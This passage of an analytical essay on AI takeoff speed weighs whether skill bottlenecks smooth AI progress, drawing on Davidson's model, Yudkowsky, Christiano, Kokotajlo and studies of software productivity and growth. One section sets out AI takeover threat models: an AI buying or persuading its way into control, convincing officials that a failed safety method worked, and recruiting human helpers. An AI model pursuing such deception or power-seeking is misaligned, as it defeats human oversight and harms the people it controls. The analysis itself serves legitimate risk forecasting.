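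The jump improved slides much more than it changed the jobs that involve them. Mollick does not expect the new slides to replace consultants, who also have to win people's agreement and understand unwritten rules. Users also could not yet edit the pictures. He predicts many such "lurches" and says each one so far has left more work that needs people. That fits the bottleneck argument as long as other weaknesses soon become the new limit. The next limit may also be something other than a skill, such as the pace of clinical trials.

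### Why the last gap might be small

Developers gain most by improving an AI system's weakest skill. If nine skills are at 1,000 and the tenth is at 1, doubling the tenth nearly doubles output, while doubling any of the others adds about 0.05 per cent. Mollick reports that AI systems improved rapidly at mathematics once it had become an obvious barrier. If money and effort reliably improve a weak skill, developers will usually raise it before it falls far behind. Money and effort don't reliably help in Bostrom's case of a late insight, because nobody knows what to look for.

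AI Impacts argues that the cost of reaching a valuable threshold offsets much of the gain. Nuclear weapons fit this argument because they were a jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously per dollar. But concentrated effort can make the end of a bottleneck more abrupt. Mollick expects little warning when a laboratory solves a problem that many have been working on.

Christiano's point that worse versions come before better ones also applies to the last skill, so the final rise would take as long as that skill takes to improve. Yudkowsky accepts that precursors usually exist but doubts that they will give people time to react. He notes that one hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did.

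Tasks also differ in how much of a skill they need. A telephone agent has to remember one conversation, an accountant a year of dealings with a client, and a factory manager much more. An AI whose memory gradually lengthened would take over these jobs one after another, even if memory was the last skill it lacked for all of them.

### Davidson's model of the spread

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built a formal model of this spread of difficulty and used it to estimate that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. The model ranks AI systems by "effective compute", the amount of computation used to train them, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and harder tasks in the model need more effective compute.

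In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's best guess was that automating every task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating the first 20 per cent. He interpolated the requirements for the tasks in between, which meant assuming how they were spaced. If they were spread evenly, each tenfold increase in effective compute would let AI do another fifth of all tasks.

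There was little evidence for the size of this gap in computation between AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs and AI that can do all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, one argument started from people of low ability, who can perhaps do 20 per cent of jobs. Human brains differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small gap. Another argument compared GPT-3 with GPT-4. GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much computation, yet the improvement seemed smaller than the step from a fifth of jobs to all of them, which suggests a larger gap. Davidson settled on a range from tenfold to a billionfold, with the most weight near 10,000.

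In Davidson's central scenario, effective compute at first grows about tenfold a year, and at that pace closing the gap would take four years. AI then begins to speed up the research that produces better AI, which shortens the time to about three years. The tasks AI cannot yet do still slow that research but do not stop it, because Davidson sets the elasticity of substitution at about two-thirds.

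Even in this smooth model, AI can master the last tasks in quick succession. If tasks are evenly spread, AI needs only about 12 per cent more effective compute to do all of them than to do 99 per cent of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that increase takes less than three weeks. People watching the economy might find it hard to tell this from a sudden jump.

The model rules out real jumps by assumption, because it leaves out the possibility of a new method that would make the amount of computation matter much less. Davidson allowed for this by raising his own probability of a very fast takeoff by 5 to 10 per cent. He also acknowledged omissions that could make takeoff slower. The model assumes that workers move to the remaining tasks as soon as AI takes over their old ones, which is unrealistic when AI takes over a whole job. It also leaves out limits on training data and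 whether investment in AI would be profitable. Epoch AI set out to build a model in which firms decide how much to invest.

Some of the dates in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* soon looked too late. Davidson had guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten found far too conservative the year the report came out. His central forecast of human-level AI in 2043 also came to look late compared with a revised estimate of 2040 from Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier model he had built on. Even so, a later review called his model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

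The three-year estimate is hard to check because there is no agreed test for its starting point, when AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. Davidson thought the systems of the time were far from that point, but Scott Alexander was already unsure about this in a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten.

### Candidates for the last gap

Long-term memory looks like the weakness most likely to produce a late jump in capability. GPT-5 scored zero on it, and Mollick notes that it had barely improved while reading, mathematics and reasoning were improving fast. But that evidence is from 2025 and does not show how large the gap is in late 2026.

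Memory's importance also depends on how well AI systems can work around its absence, for example by saving notes to files and reading them later. Suppose the other nine skills are all at 64, about GPT-5's average for them, and the elasticity is 0.5. If memory with these workarounds is effectively at 1, raising it to 64 would multiply output by about seven. If it is at 10, the same improvement would raise output by only about half. A test that scores memory at zero cannot distinguish these cases, but developers could do so by measuring how much the notes help on long jobs.

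Past weaknesses suggest that a gap in AI systems' skills can close quickly. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* (2025) notes that in July 2025 AI systems still struggled with the video game Pokémon, which requires long-term memory and consistent planning. It compares this with 2019, when they struggled to talk coherently. They could hold a conversation within a few years, but people could see the skill improving over a series of better models.

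Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster in 2026, without a matching jump in Epoch AI's index. Other weaknesses may have begun to limit the models soon after this one eased. But a small gain in ability may also produce a large gain in score on this test, so the rise is only weak evidence of how closely one bottleneck follows another.

A sudden jump is less likely if the last missing skill is physical work. Developers can copy a better memory to millions of running systems, but somebody has to build each robot. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a traveller who brings the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even with everyone's help, the Romans would need centuries to develop the coal, steel, plastics and microchip industries first. The usual reply is that a very capable AI would find shortcuts, such as robots that build the factories. It might, but these would still take some time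 to build.

Judgement is the hardest of the three to assess. Many judgement calls have no answer that a computer can check, which is one reason Toner expects AI to remain uneven. Judgement is probably several skills, since choosing a research question has little in common with knowing whom to trust. Jobs need these skills in different amounts, so AI may take over the work gradually. But one new training method could improve many of them together, and nobody has measured how distinct they are.

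The writer Tomas Pueyo thinks even AI's weakest skills will eventually be better than ours, because AI keeps improving while human ability stays roughly fixed. Mollick answers that a problem such as memory may prove harder than researchers expect and leave people with work to do for a long time. His answer makes an early end to human work less likely, but the longer an essential weakness lasts while AI's other skills improve, the larger the jump will be when it is fixed.

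Developers could estimate the size of that jump by having people supply the weak skill and seeing how much the rest of the system can do. In the earlier calculation for the automated medical reviews, leaving 1 per cent of the work to humans cut the speed-up from about 1,400 times to 93, so automating that last part would make the reviews about 15 times faster. The 1 per cent is an assumption, but review teams could measure the real share by recording the hours they spend on the steps the software cannot do.

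## Which goals need many skills

A missing skill holds an AI system back only if its goal requires that skill. An AI that cannot control a robot cannot lay bricks, but it may be very good at trading shares. The first premise of the bottleneck argument is that the outcomes that matter in a takeoff require many different skills. We therefore need to check this premise separately for each outcome.

World output fits the premise best. It is the value of everything people produce, from rice to dentistry, so almost every skill contributes to it and no single skill accounts for much of the total. Goods are also poor substitutes for one another, as in the economy of essays and buildings. Both averaging and the shifting constraint should therefore smooth its growth. If Christiano's doubling test, which relies on output, is the right test of takeoff, that favours the gradualists.

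### What output figures miss

Output can grow smoothly even when a technology improves suddenly. Suppose a typical basket of goods costs £100 to produce, and AI can help produce half of it. If AI makes that half ten times cheaper, the basket costs £55, and the same resources produce 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI makes it 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over £50, and the same resources produce twice as many. The second AI is a thousand times better than the first at making those goods, but it raises output by only another 10 per cent.

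That is a fair description of how much consumers gain if they want the whole basket, but a poor one of what the AI can do. If the goods in the cheap half include drones or computer chips, the difference between the two cases could decide a war.

Output also leaves out much of what people get for free. *Heretical Thoughts on AI* quotes a remark that anyone who predicted online video would add nothing meaningful to economic growth would have been right. One reader replied that he had used videos to make several home repairs that he would once have hired a professional to do. The repairs made him better off, but they may have lowered measured output because he didn't pay anyone to do them.

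The figures also don't cover production that serves no human buyer. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that GDP could describe even a takeoff that wiped out humanity, if someone found a way to price what the AIs then built for themselves.

Christiano calls growth in output "a good barometer for other transformative effects, including large military advantages", in a passage that *Heretical Thoughts on AI* reproduces. He expects AI that can produce growth of about 50 per cent a year to exist before AI that can produce 100 per cent, probably by some years. Output also sets an upper limit on what a takeover requires, because an AI that controlled more than half of the world's production could probably win by brute force, without any untested method of persuasion.

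### Yudkowsky's steady trend

Yudkowsky doubts that economic growth will speed up in time to give warning of a takeoff. In his discussion with Christiano, he said he expected growth to continue at about its usual rate until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He thinks laws and institutions keep output on trend by blocking small improvements. Flawless machine translation, for instance, would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because few of them involve language. A slightly better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have achieved nothing because e-gold was already illegal. Bitcoin grew because it evaded regulators for long enough.

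He has also said, apparently seriously, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his reasoning is that AI could cause a catastrophe without the government approval that a self-driving car needs.

This is also a bottleneck argument, in which the scarce input is permission. It implies that output will keep growing smoothly because of rules that an AI seeking power could ignore.

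Christiano replied that AI could improve many things that governments do allow, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some places might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. A commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI* adds that countries would probably drop rules at 20 or 30 per cent annual growth that they keep at 2 or 3 per cent, because those that kept them would see others pulling ahead. An economy growing at 25 per cent a year doubles in about three years, while one growing at 2.5 per cent takes 28.

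Yudkowsky answers that rich countries can all make the same choice for a very long time, as they do in rejecting open borders. The example is good, but no rich country has tried open borders. Competition between countries can start only after one has let AI transform its economy and the others have noticed. The commenter's reply is therefore much stronger for a takeoff lasting ten years than for one lasting ten months.

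Even willing firms need time to install new technology. If AI went from modestly useful to far beyond human ability in three years, a four-year doubling of output would be unlikely beforehand. That takeoff would probably count as fast under Christiano's test because it was short, even if AI had improved without any sudden jump.

### Power before growth

Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters should care mainly about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks this could easily come before economic growth speeds up. AI's abilities would cause both, each after some delay, so they would arrive together only if much the same abilities caused both and the delays were similar.

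Because of delays alone, people could lose control before growth accelerates, even if AI gains the economic skills first. Suppose AI that can transform the economy exists in 2030, but firms need five years to build factories and replace old products. If AI that can take political control exists in 2032 and needs one year to take it, people would lose control in 2033, two years before growth accelerated.

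Kokotajlo describes other ways output could lag. In a cold war, governments might keep the best AI research off the market. Research might also move so fast that laboratories build a more dangerous generation of AI before an earlier one has affected growth.

Kokotajlo also offers a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be close to its old trend, and its growth accelerated only around 1850. Figures for single countries weaken the example. Britain's population grew by about 0.13 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by about 0.4 per cent a year over the next two centuries, so something had changed there well before world growth accelerated. Kokotajlo accepted that the leading country's output is a better measure than the world's, and that the precedent supports him less than he had thought.

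His most important argument is a dilemma for anyone who relies on output for warning. If AI gains the strategically important skills together, it will go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything, and output will give little notice. If it gains them separately, the skills that bring power may come before the ones that bring growth.

The second possibility is awkward for gradualists because it follows from their own third premise, that AI systems gain different skills at different times. Someone who accepts that premise cannot take for granted that the economic skills will come first. There is some reason to expect this, since AI companies earn money by selling useful work and aim their research accordingly. But the same research could also produce political or military skills along the way.

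Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by what happens before the first potential point of no return. He would ask whether there are accidents serious enough to serve as warnings, whether people in charge understand the risks, whether several actors share the lead, whether their AI systems differ from one another, and how strange the world has already become. Nobody can plot these on a graph, but he prefers them because they are what people hope a slow takeoff will provide. He thinks it is better to make a relevant definition more precise than to start with a precise but irrelevant one.

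### Whether power needs fewer skills

An economy has to keep supplying everything people need, whereas someone who wants power over others only has to beat the opposition and can choose where to compete.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why winning in politics or war might take fewer skills than speeding up a whole economy. It may turn out to be easier for AI, much as other skills have arrived in an order that surprised researchers. Cost also matters less. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would have to replace about 7,300 workers earning $50,000 a year to pay for itself, but it could still be well worth the money as a political faction's secret adviser.

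If the method meant to make an AI safe had failed, the AI might only have to persuade officials that the method had worked, rather than win an open contest. Respected people would probably be saying so already, and the AI could support them against those calling for more safeguards.

Destruction may need fewer skills still. Kokotajlo claims that dozens of actors could already cause a global catastrophe, while none can noticeably speed up world growth. Jones's warning about weak links applies here. Running a city's water supply takes every skill involved. An attacker needs only the skill best suited to the easiest target, so the attacker's overall ability can jump as sharply as that skill does.

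Keeping power may take more skills than causing destruction. An AI that shut down the electricity grid would also shut down its own computers, and it could not run the grid without skills in repair, supply and planning. This restores some of the first premise's force. But rulers don't usually do such work themselves. After a coup, most engineers and clerks go on doing their jobs, and the new government needs their obedience more than skills of its own. An AI that could secure the same obedience would not need to know how to repair the grid itself.

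### Plans that avoid a weak skill

An AI with uneven skills can choose a plan that suits its strengths. How much bottlenecks smooth a takeoff therefore depends on how many skills the best available plan needs.

Suppose an AI wants control of a company. Its skill levels are 1 in robotics, 3 in persuasion, 6 in finance and 8 in law, and the weakest skill in each plan determines how well that plan works:

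| Plan | Skills needed | Strength at first | Strength if persuasion rises to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a rival company | Robotics, finance, law | 1 | 1 |
| Buy the company | Finance, law | 6 | 6 |
| Win over its directors | Persuasion, law | 3 | 8 |

The AI can choose a plan that avoids its worst weakness. At first its best plan is to buy the company, and its poor robotics makes no difference, so a list of every skill it lacks would greatly understate what it could do. But when its persuasion improves a hundredfold, its best plan improves only from 6 to 8, because it still needs the law to take control.

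If persuasion alone were enough, the AI's ability to reach its goal would rise from 6 to 300. The bottleneck argument fails for any goal with at least one plan like this, even if every other plan needs dozens of skills. To defend the first premise, someone has to show that no such plan exists, which is much harder than showing that the obvious plans are complicated.

Even raising world output might be possible with a plan that relies mostly on one skill. In his commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky sketches what he calls a science-fiction scenario in which somebody uses a language model to persuade voters in a few rich countries to open their borders and allow more housing, and world output doubles in four years. The AI only removes a political obstacle, and people supply the other skills.

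An AI with money can similarly hire people to do what it cannot, such as an engineer to design a bridge or a builder to do the physical work. It can also start small. Kokotajlo cites Hernán Cortés, who conquered Mexico in about two years and whose early successes helped him gather more strength. Local allies supplied most of his fighters, so he did not have to bring an army large enough to win.

Hiring also takes skill, however. The AI has to find the right people, decide whom to trust and recognise bad work, which can be difficult without some of the skill it is trying to buy. AI systems have been weak at these kinds of judgement. Employees also work at human speed, so a plan that would take the AI an hour by itself may take them months, and some of them may work out what the plan is for.

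An AI can recruit people who have the skills it lacks, but it may lose its advantage in speed. Working through people takes time, which lets others respond, and a rival may be able to hire the same engineers. Whether the delay prevents a sudden takeover depends on how much work the plan needs from people. Paying one official to approve a contract might take an afternoon, while building a chip factory would take years.

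### Payoff thresholds

Some goals bring no reward until an ability reaches a certain level. Suppose a people's best boats can travel 80 kilometres, their range improves by 10 per cent a year, and the nearest uninhabited island is 100 kilometres away. For two years the better boats bring no new land. In the third year the people reach the island and may double their territory, although the boats have improved at the same rate as before.

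World output comes from many tasks that need different levels of skill, so it should grow fairly steadily as AI improves. For example, an AI that becomes slightly better at reading contracts becomes useful to a few more law firms. Seizing a government is closer to all-or-nothing, because someone who almost succeeds usually goes to prison instead of gaining partial control.

AI Impacts replies that the cost of reaching a valuable threshold rises until it offsets most of the gain. It gives the example of guns that become far more useful above a certain bullet speed. It concludes that progress in the things people value should be, if anything, smoother than progress on technical measures such as bullet speed.

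This is a good reason to expect smooth progress in value for money, but a much weaker reason to expect it in power, because the new gun is equally deadly whatever it cost. A government that paid a hundred times the usual price for such guns could still defeat an army armed with the old ones. Similarly, the high price of the first very capable AI systems would slow their spread through the economy but might not stop one rich actor from using a single system against its rivals.

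The reply also works only for thresholds that developers can foresee and can reach by spending more. It probably holds for most visible commercial goals, because AI companies spend enormous sums on them. But few companies openly invest in the ability to take over a country, and progress towards it may come as a side effect of other work.

AI Impacts also points out that thresholds are not special to AI. Even if thresholds often turned steady progress into sudden gains, we would still need a reason to think AI is especially likely to cross a large one. One possible reason is that gaining power is unusually all-or-nothing, because a failed attempt warns everyone else. But that would apply to any technology that greatly helped one side, so AI differs mainly in how many kinds of contest it could affect.

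### A biology laboratory and a simulated network

Two tests reported in 2026 measured whether AI could help people complete a long task from beginning to end. In one, published in February, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of biology laboratory tasks with or without help from AI models of mid-2025. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five.

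The bottleneck argument predicts a result like this when AI supplies the knowledge and novices have to supply the practical skill. Good advice cannot make up for inexperience if poor practical skill is the usual cause of failure. In effect, the trial also tested whether AI could get around a weakness in manual skill by relying on a person to do the manual work, and it found no sign that this worked.

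The trial was too small to show that AI help made no difference. Four of about 77 attempts succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 per cent, and the help might have doubled a novice's chance of finishing. Counting only those who completed the whole sequence also hides any progress on individual tasks. The trial used novices, whereas an AI or a person with money could hire someone experienced. It is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable than those tested.

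In the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated network attack, by contrast, AI quickly went from getting about halfway to often finishing. One model completed 16 steps on average. The next finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to results from April 2026, and a later result was 6 of 10.

The AI performs every step through a computer, so a better model may improve at most of them together. If the steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, the AI could go from completing 16 steps on average to finishing 3 attempts in 10 with a drop in the failure rate per step from only about 4.7 to 3.7 per cent. So a long list of steps is poor evidence that a goal needs many skills in the sense that matters to the first premise.

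With only ten attempts, two equally good systems could also easily succeed three times and six times by chance. Success in a simulation is weaker evidence about a real network, where staff may notice the intruder and respond. The value of an attack may also rise more smoothly than the number of complete successes, because an intruder who gets halfway may already be able to steal something.

The contrast between the two tests fits the view that bottlenecks depend more on the kinds of skill a task needs than on its length. But the tests differed in too many other ways to establish that view, including the models they used and whether a person or an AI did the work. A fairer comparison would give the same models two tasks of equal length, one entirely on a computer and one with a few steps that a person had to do by hand.

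## Evidence from past technologies, firms and economic growth

If bottlenecks smooth progress, a large gain in one part of a process should usually produce a smaller gain in the whole. Records of past technologies, software companies and national economies provide evidence of how often that has happened.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuous jumps in progress. Before completing the search, it had verified around five that each equaled more than about ten years of progress on measures it considered natural and desirable, and knew of several other likely cases. It considers such jumps rare, so it argues that anyone who expects one near AGI needs a reason specific to AI.

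Five jumps would be a lot in a sample of 50 trends but very few in a sample of 5,000. People remember dramatic inventions, so a search that starts from famous cases will overestimate how common jumps are. Sparse records can also create false jumps, because many small improvements look like one large one if only two measurements survive from a 30-year period.

Even if jumps are rare on any one measure, people who track many measures may still see them often. If each measure has a one in a thousand chance of jumping in a given year, someone who follows 100 of them for ten years has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one jump. AI researchers follow many benchmarks, so a jump on one of them is weak evidence that AI in general progresses in jumps.

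If the bottleneck argument is right, broad measures should also jump less often than narrow ones. AI Impacts finds this plausible. It reasons that if a new technology suddenly did something important, some broader measure that people already tracked would jump too, and it can think of few such cases. But it had not specifically checked whether important technologies begin with larger jumps. It had also not investigated the claim that the program AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play several games with one system, which would count against the argument.

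A better test would pair each component with the system it belongs to. For example, researchers could take every sudden gain in the power of ship engines and measure how much the cost of moving a tonne of freight fell. Even then, freight costs might fall smoothly just because owners replace their ships slowly. Researchers can rarely tell from historical data alone whether a missing ability or slow adoption held a system back.

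### A company that doubled its code

Software firms record each stage of their work, so researchers can trace a gain from one stage to the next. Programmers submit changes as "pull requests", batches of code that colleagues usually review before merging them into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

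The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Even that is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, and one of the stricter statistical methods found no significant effect.

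The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, because it also had more developers, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Review changed in several ways:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

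These figures imply that the number of reviews with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39). If the company had still required comments on the same share of reviews, and reviewers could not have worked faster, its output would have risen 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. It avoided this bottleneck by accepting comments on a smaller share.

Careful review also slowed. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received written human comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more pull requests skipped this review.

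The extra output would be worth less if human review had been catching serious problems. He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and AI-written ones did not lead to unusually many bug fixes by the same author. If those measures are right, the company could do without a good deal of the review people had been doing. But they miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

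Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, the study has no data on what the added code achieved for customers. The company also had new code, generous AI budgets and a strong push from management, so its gains are probably near the upper end of what firms have managed. In its older code repositories, the estimated gain from adopting AI was only 12 per cent and not statistically significant, compared with 44 per cent in newer ones.

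Human review has not fallen everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories of open-source AI software. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, a similar share to early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submits. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in another open-source sample, most pull requests that people produced with AI closed without any explicit review.

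### From code to released software

Developers can submit more pull requests without finishing more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured each stage between pull requests and finished software for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared each pair over the following 30 weeks.

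They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, and two kinds of agent, one that the developer supervises and one that works alone. The table gives the increase at each stage, from lines of code to public releases. A "commit" is a small set of changes that a developer saves together.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the formula below | All three kinds of tool |
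|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | taken as given | 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 150% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 30% |

The last column adds up effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated separately. The 30 per cent figure for releases includes no effect from agents that work alone, because those agents cannot publish releases themselves. If they free developers to publish more releases, the figure is too low.

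To estimate how strongly the stages complement each other, Demirer and colleagues use a version of the elasticity formula. If output at one stage is multiplied by *G*, output at the next is multiplied by:

[*θG*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is how much a small gain at one stage raises output at the next, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between the earlier stage's output and the human effort that the next stage needs. The best fit to the autocomplete figures is a *θ* of about 0.75 and a *σ* of about 0.25. With those values, 3.28 times as many lines of code produce 1.54 times as many files, then 1.30 times as many commits, and so on. Autocomplete that wrote unlimited code would still raise releases by less than 10 per cent.

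This is unusually direct evidence for strong complementarity, but the estimate is fragile. It comes from fitting two parameters to five results, and it assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages as before. It also depends heavily on how steeply the gain falls between lines of code and files. If AI led developers to accept wordier code that did no more, the line count would overstate the original gain and the estimated elasticity would be too low. Demirer and colleagues think wordiness matters little for autocomplete, because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

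Developers may adopt AI agents at times when they are about to work harder anyway, which would account for some of the rise in their output. Those who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features were briefly more active, but the increase soon disappeared. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23 per cent more commits, and that increase lasted. The rise for supervised AI agents was 109 per cent, so the timing of adoption can explain only part of it.

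Release counts can also miss improvements in what each release contains. A team that publishes an update every month may put twice as much into each one without publishing more often, so part of the gain that seemed to disappear may have gone into larger or better releases. Unlike commits, releases rose gradually after developers adopted agents, so a two-year study might find a larger effect.

The two studies give different explanations for why gains grow over time, which affects how long the lags should last. He et al. link the growth to developers' accumulated use of AI, though they could not separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer et al. found that early Claude Code users' gains rose sharply when a better model appeared, while early autocomplete users' gains stayed flat during a period without one. If the gains depend mainly on practice and reorganisation, today's losses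 between stages may shrink even without better AI.

Gains also look smaller in studies that cover programmers in general. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States, and that this raises code contributions by 3.6 per cent.

The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled from 2023 to mid-2026. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent.

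Downloads may have stayed flat because many of the extra apps were poor. But people have limited time for apps, so total use might not have risen even if every new one had been excellent. Good apps can also take more than three months to attract users. Flat downloads therefore suggest a limit somewhere between writing code and benefiting customers, but they don't show that the limit is a missing skill.

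Lags can also hide gains in a whole economy. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first wrote that the gains found in studies of individual tasks had not appeared in aggregate statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision of the data, he thought they had begun to appear.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti ask how much of past growth came from automation. From 1950 to 2023, productivity in American private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year. To find out where that growth came from, they split it in two:

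productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of costs × machines' extra improvement

The baseline is the growth that would have occurred if machines had improved no faster than people. The extra improvement is how much faster machines improved than people, in percentage points a year.

The baseline is hard to estimate. Pay and output data imply that labour became 2.3 per cent more effective each year, but part of that gain came from automation, because workers concentrated on the remaining tasks as machines took over others. To subtract that part, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines were taking over tasks, which official statistics don't record. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, and they call the result a "heroic measurement".

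They also assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks on which they spend the most labour. They based this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as arithmetic, tend to be easy for machines. With this assumption, they estimate that the baseline is at most −0.1 per cent a year. Since machines' share of costs averaged 35 per cent, the extra improvement in machines must have been at least about 3.7 points a year (−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.7 = 1.2).

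Switching a task to machines brings its benefit only later, as the machines improve. Jones and Tonetti therefore also calculated how much productivity would have grown if firms had kept the 1950 division of tasks between people and machines, while machines, people and other technology improved as they actually did. Productivity would have lost 87 per cent of its growth, rising by about 12 per cent in 73 years instead of more than doubling.

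This is large-scale evidence for the bottleneck argument, since machines that kept improving at a fixed list of tasks would have achieved little. But 87 per cent is only one reasonable estimate of the share of growth that came from automation. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a February talk, puts it at around half. If automation means only the act of switching tasks from people to machines, the share is zero.

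All these results depend on tasks being strong complements. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3, based partly on studies of capital and labour with estimates such as 0.3, 0.4 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.7.

Their other evidence is what businesses pay for computers. When something becomes much cheaper, its share of total spending falls if it and other things cannot easily replace each other (an elasticity of substitution below one). A computer chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of income in American private business that pays for information technology fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. An elasticity below one would explain this fall. However, the share rose during the 1990s, when computing was also becoming cheaper, so it also depends on how many tasks computers take over.

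The use of ChatGPT is a serious weakness because a modest error would change the conclusion. The published figures imply that about 1.7 per cent of the tasks still done by people were automated each year. If the true rate was 1 per cent, the baseline rises from −0.1 to about 0.9 per cent a year, and machines' minimum extra improvement falls from 3.7 points to about 1. Most growth could then have come from sources other than automation. Jones and Tonetti also changed their definition of the extra improvement between February and March 2026.

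### Why the explosion comes last

Jones and Tonetti then use their model to project future growth. In the model, automation helps people produce ideas, and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy resemble the computer industry, where productivity grew by 12.8 per cent a year, income becomes infinite around 2060. Physical limits would prevent infinite income, but the result indicates when growth would become extreme.

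Growth explodes at the end because each newly automated task then frees a larger share of the remaining workforce. In the model, automation raises the effectiveness of labour by *x*/(1 − *σ*) a year, where *x* is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over that year. If machines take over 1 per cent of all tasks in a year when people still do half of them, *x* is 2 per cent and labour becomes about 3 per cent more effective. The same step adds 14 per cent when people do a tenth of the tasks, and 71 per cent when they do a fiftieth.

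Once no task needs people, their number no longer limits anything. Machines can build more machines and produce the ideas that improve them.

The explosion would still count as gradual by Christiano's test. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, notes that the fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent growth by 2040. If growth then rose in inverse proportion to the years left before 2060, world output would complete a four-year doubling around 2047 and begin its first one-year doubling around 2056. People would have plenty of warning, although the last few years would be extraordinary.

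### The case for explosive growth

In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth could become about ten times faster. Their main reason is that AI could strengthen a feedback loop that is weak today. If an economy doubled its machines and its workers, it would produce twice as much with existing technology. It would also have twice as many researchers, who would improve the technology, so output would more than double. But an economy cannot double its workforce just because it has become richer. If AI could do people's work, the economy could turn extra output into extra workers by buying more hardware, and each round of growth would then make the next one faster.

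They weighed this against objections that included regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was not justified.

Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is compatible with the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, in which growth also explodes once machines can do everything. The disagreement is about how soon that will happen. If machines kept taking over 1.7 per cent of people's remaining tasks each year, as they have in the past, automating 90 per cent of today's work would take about 137 years. Doing so in ten years, as in one of Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, would require firms to automate nearly 14 times faster.

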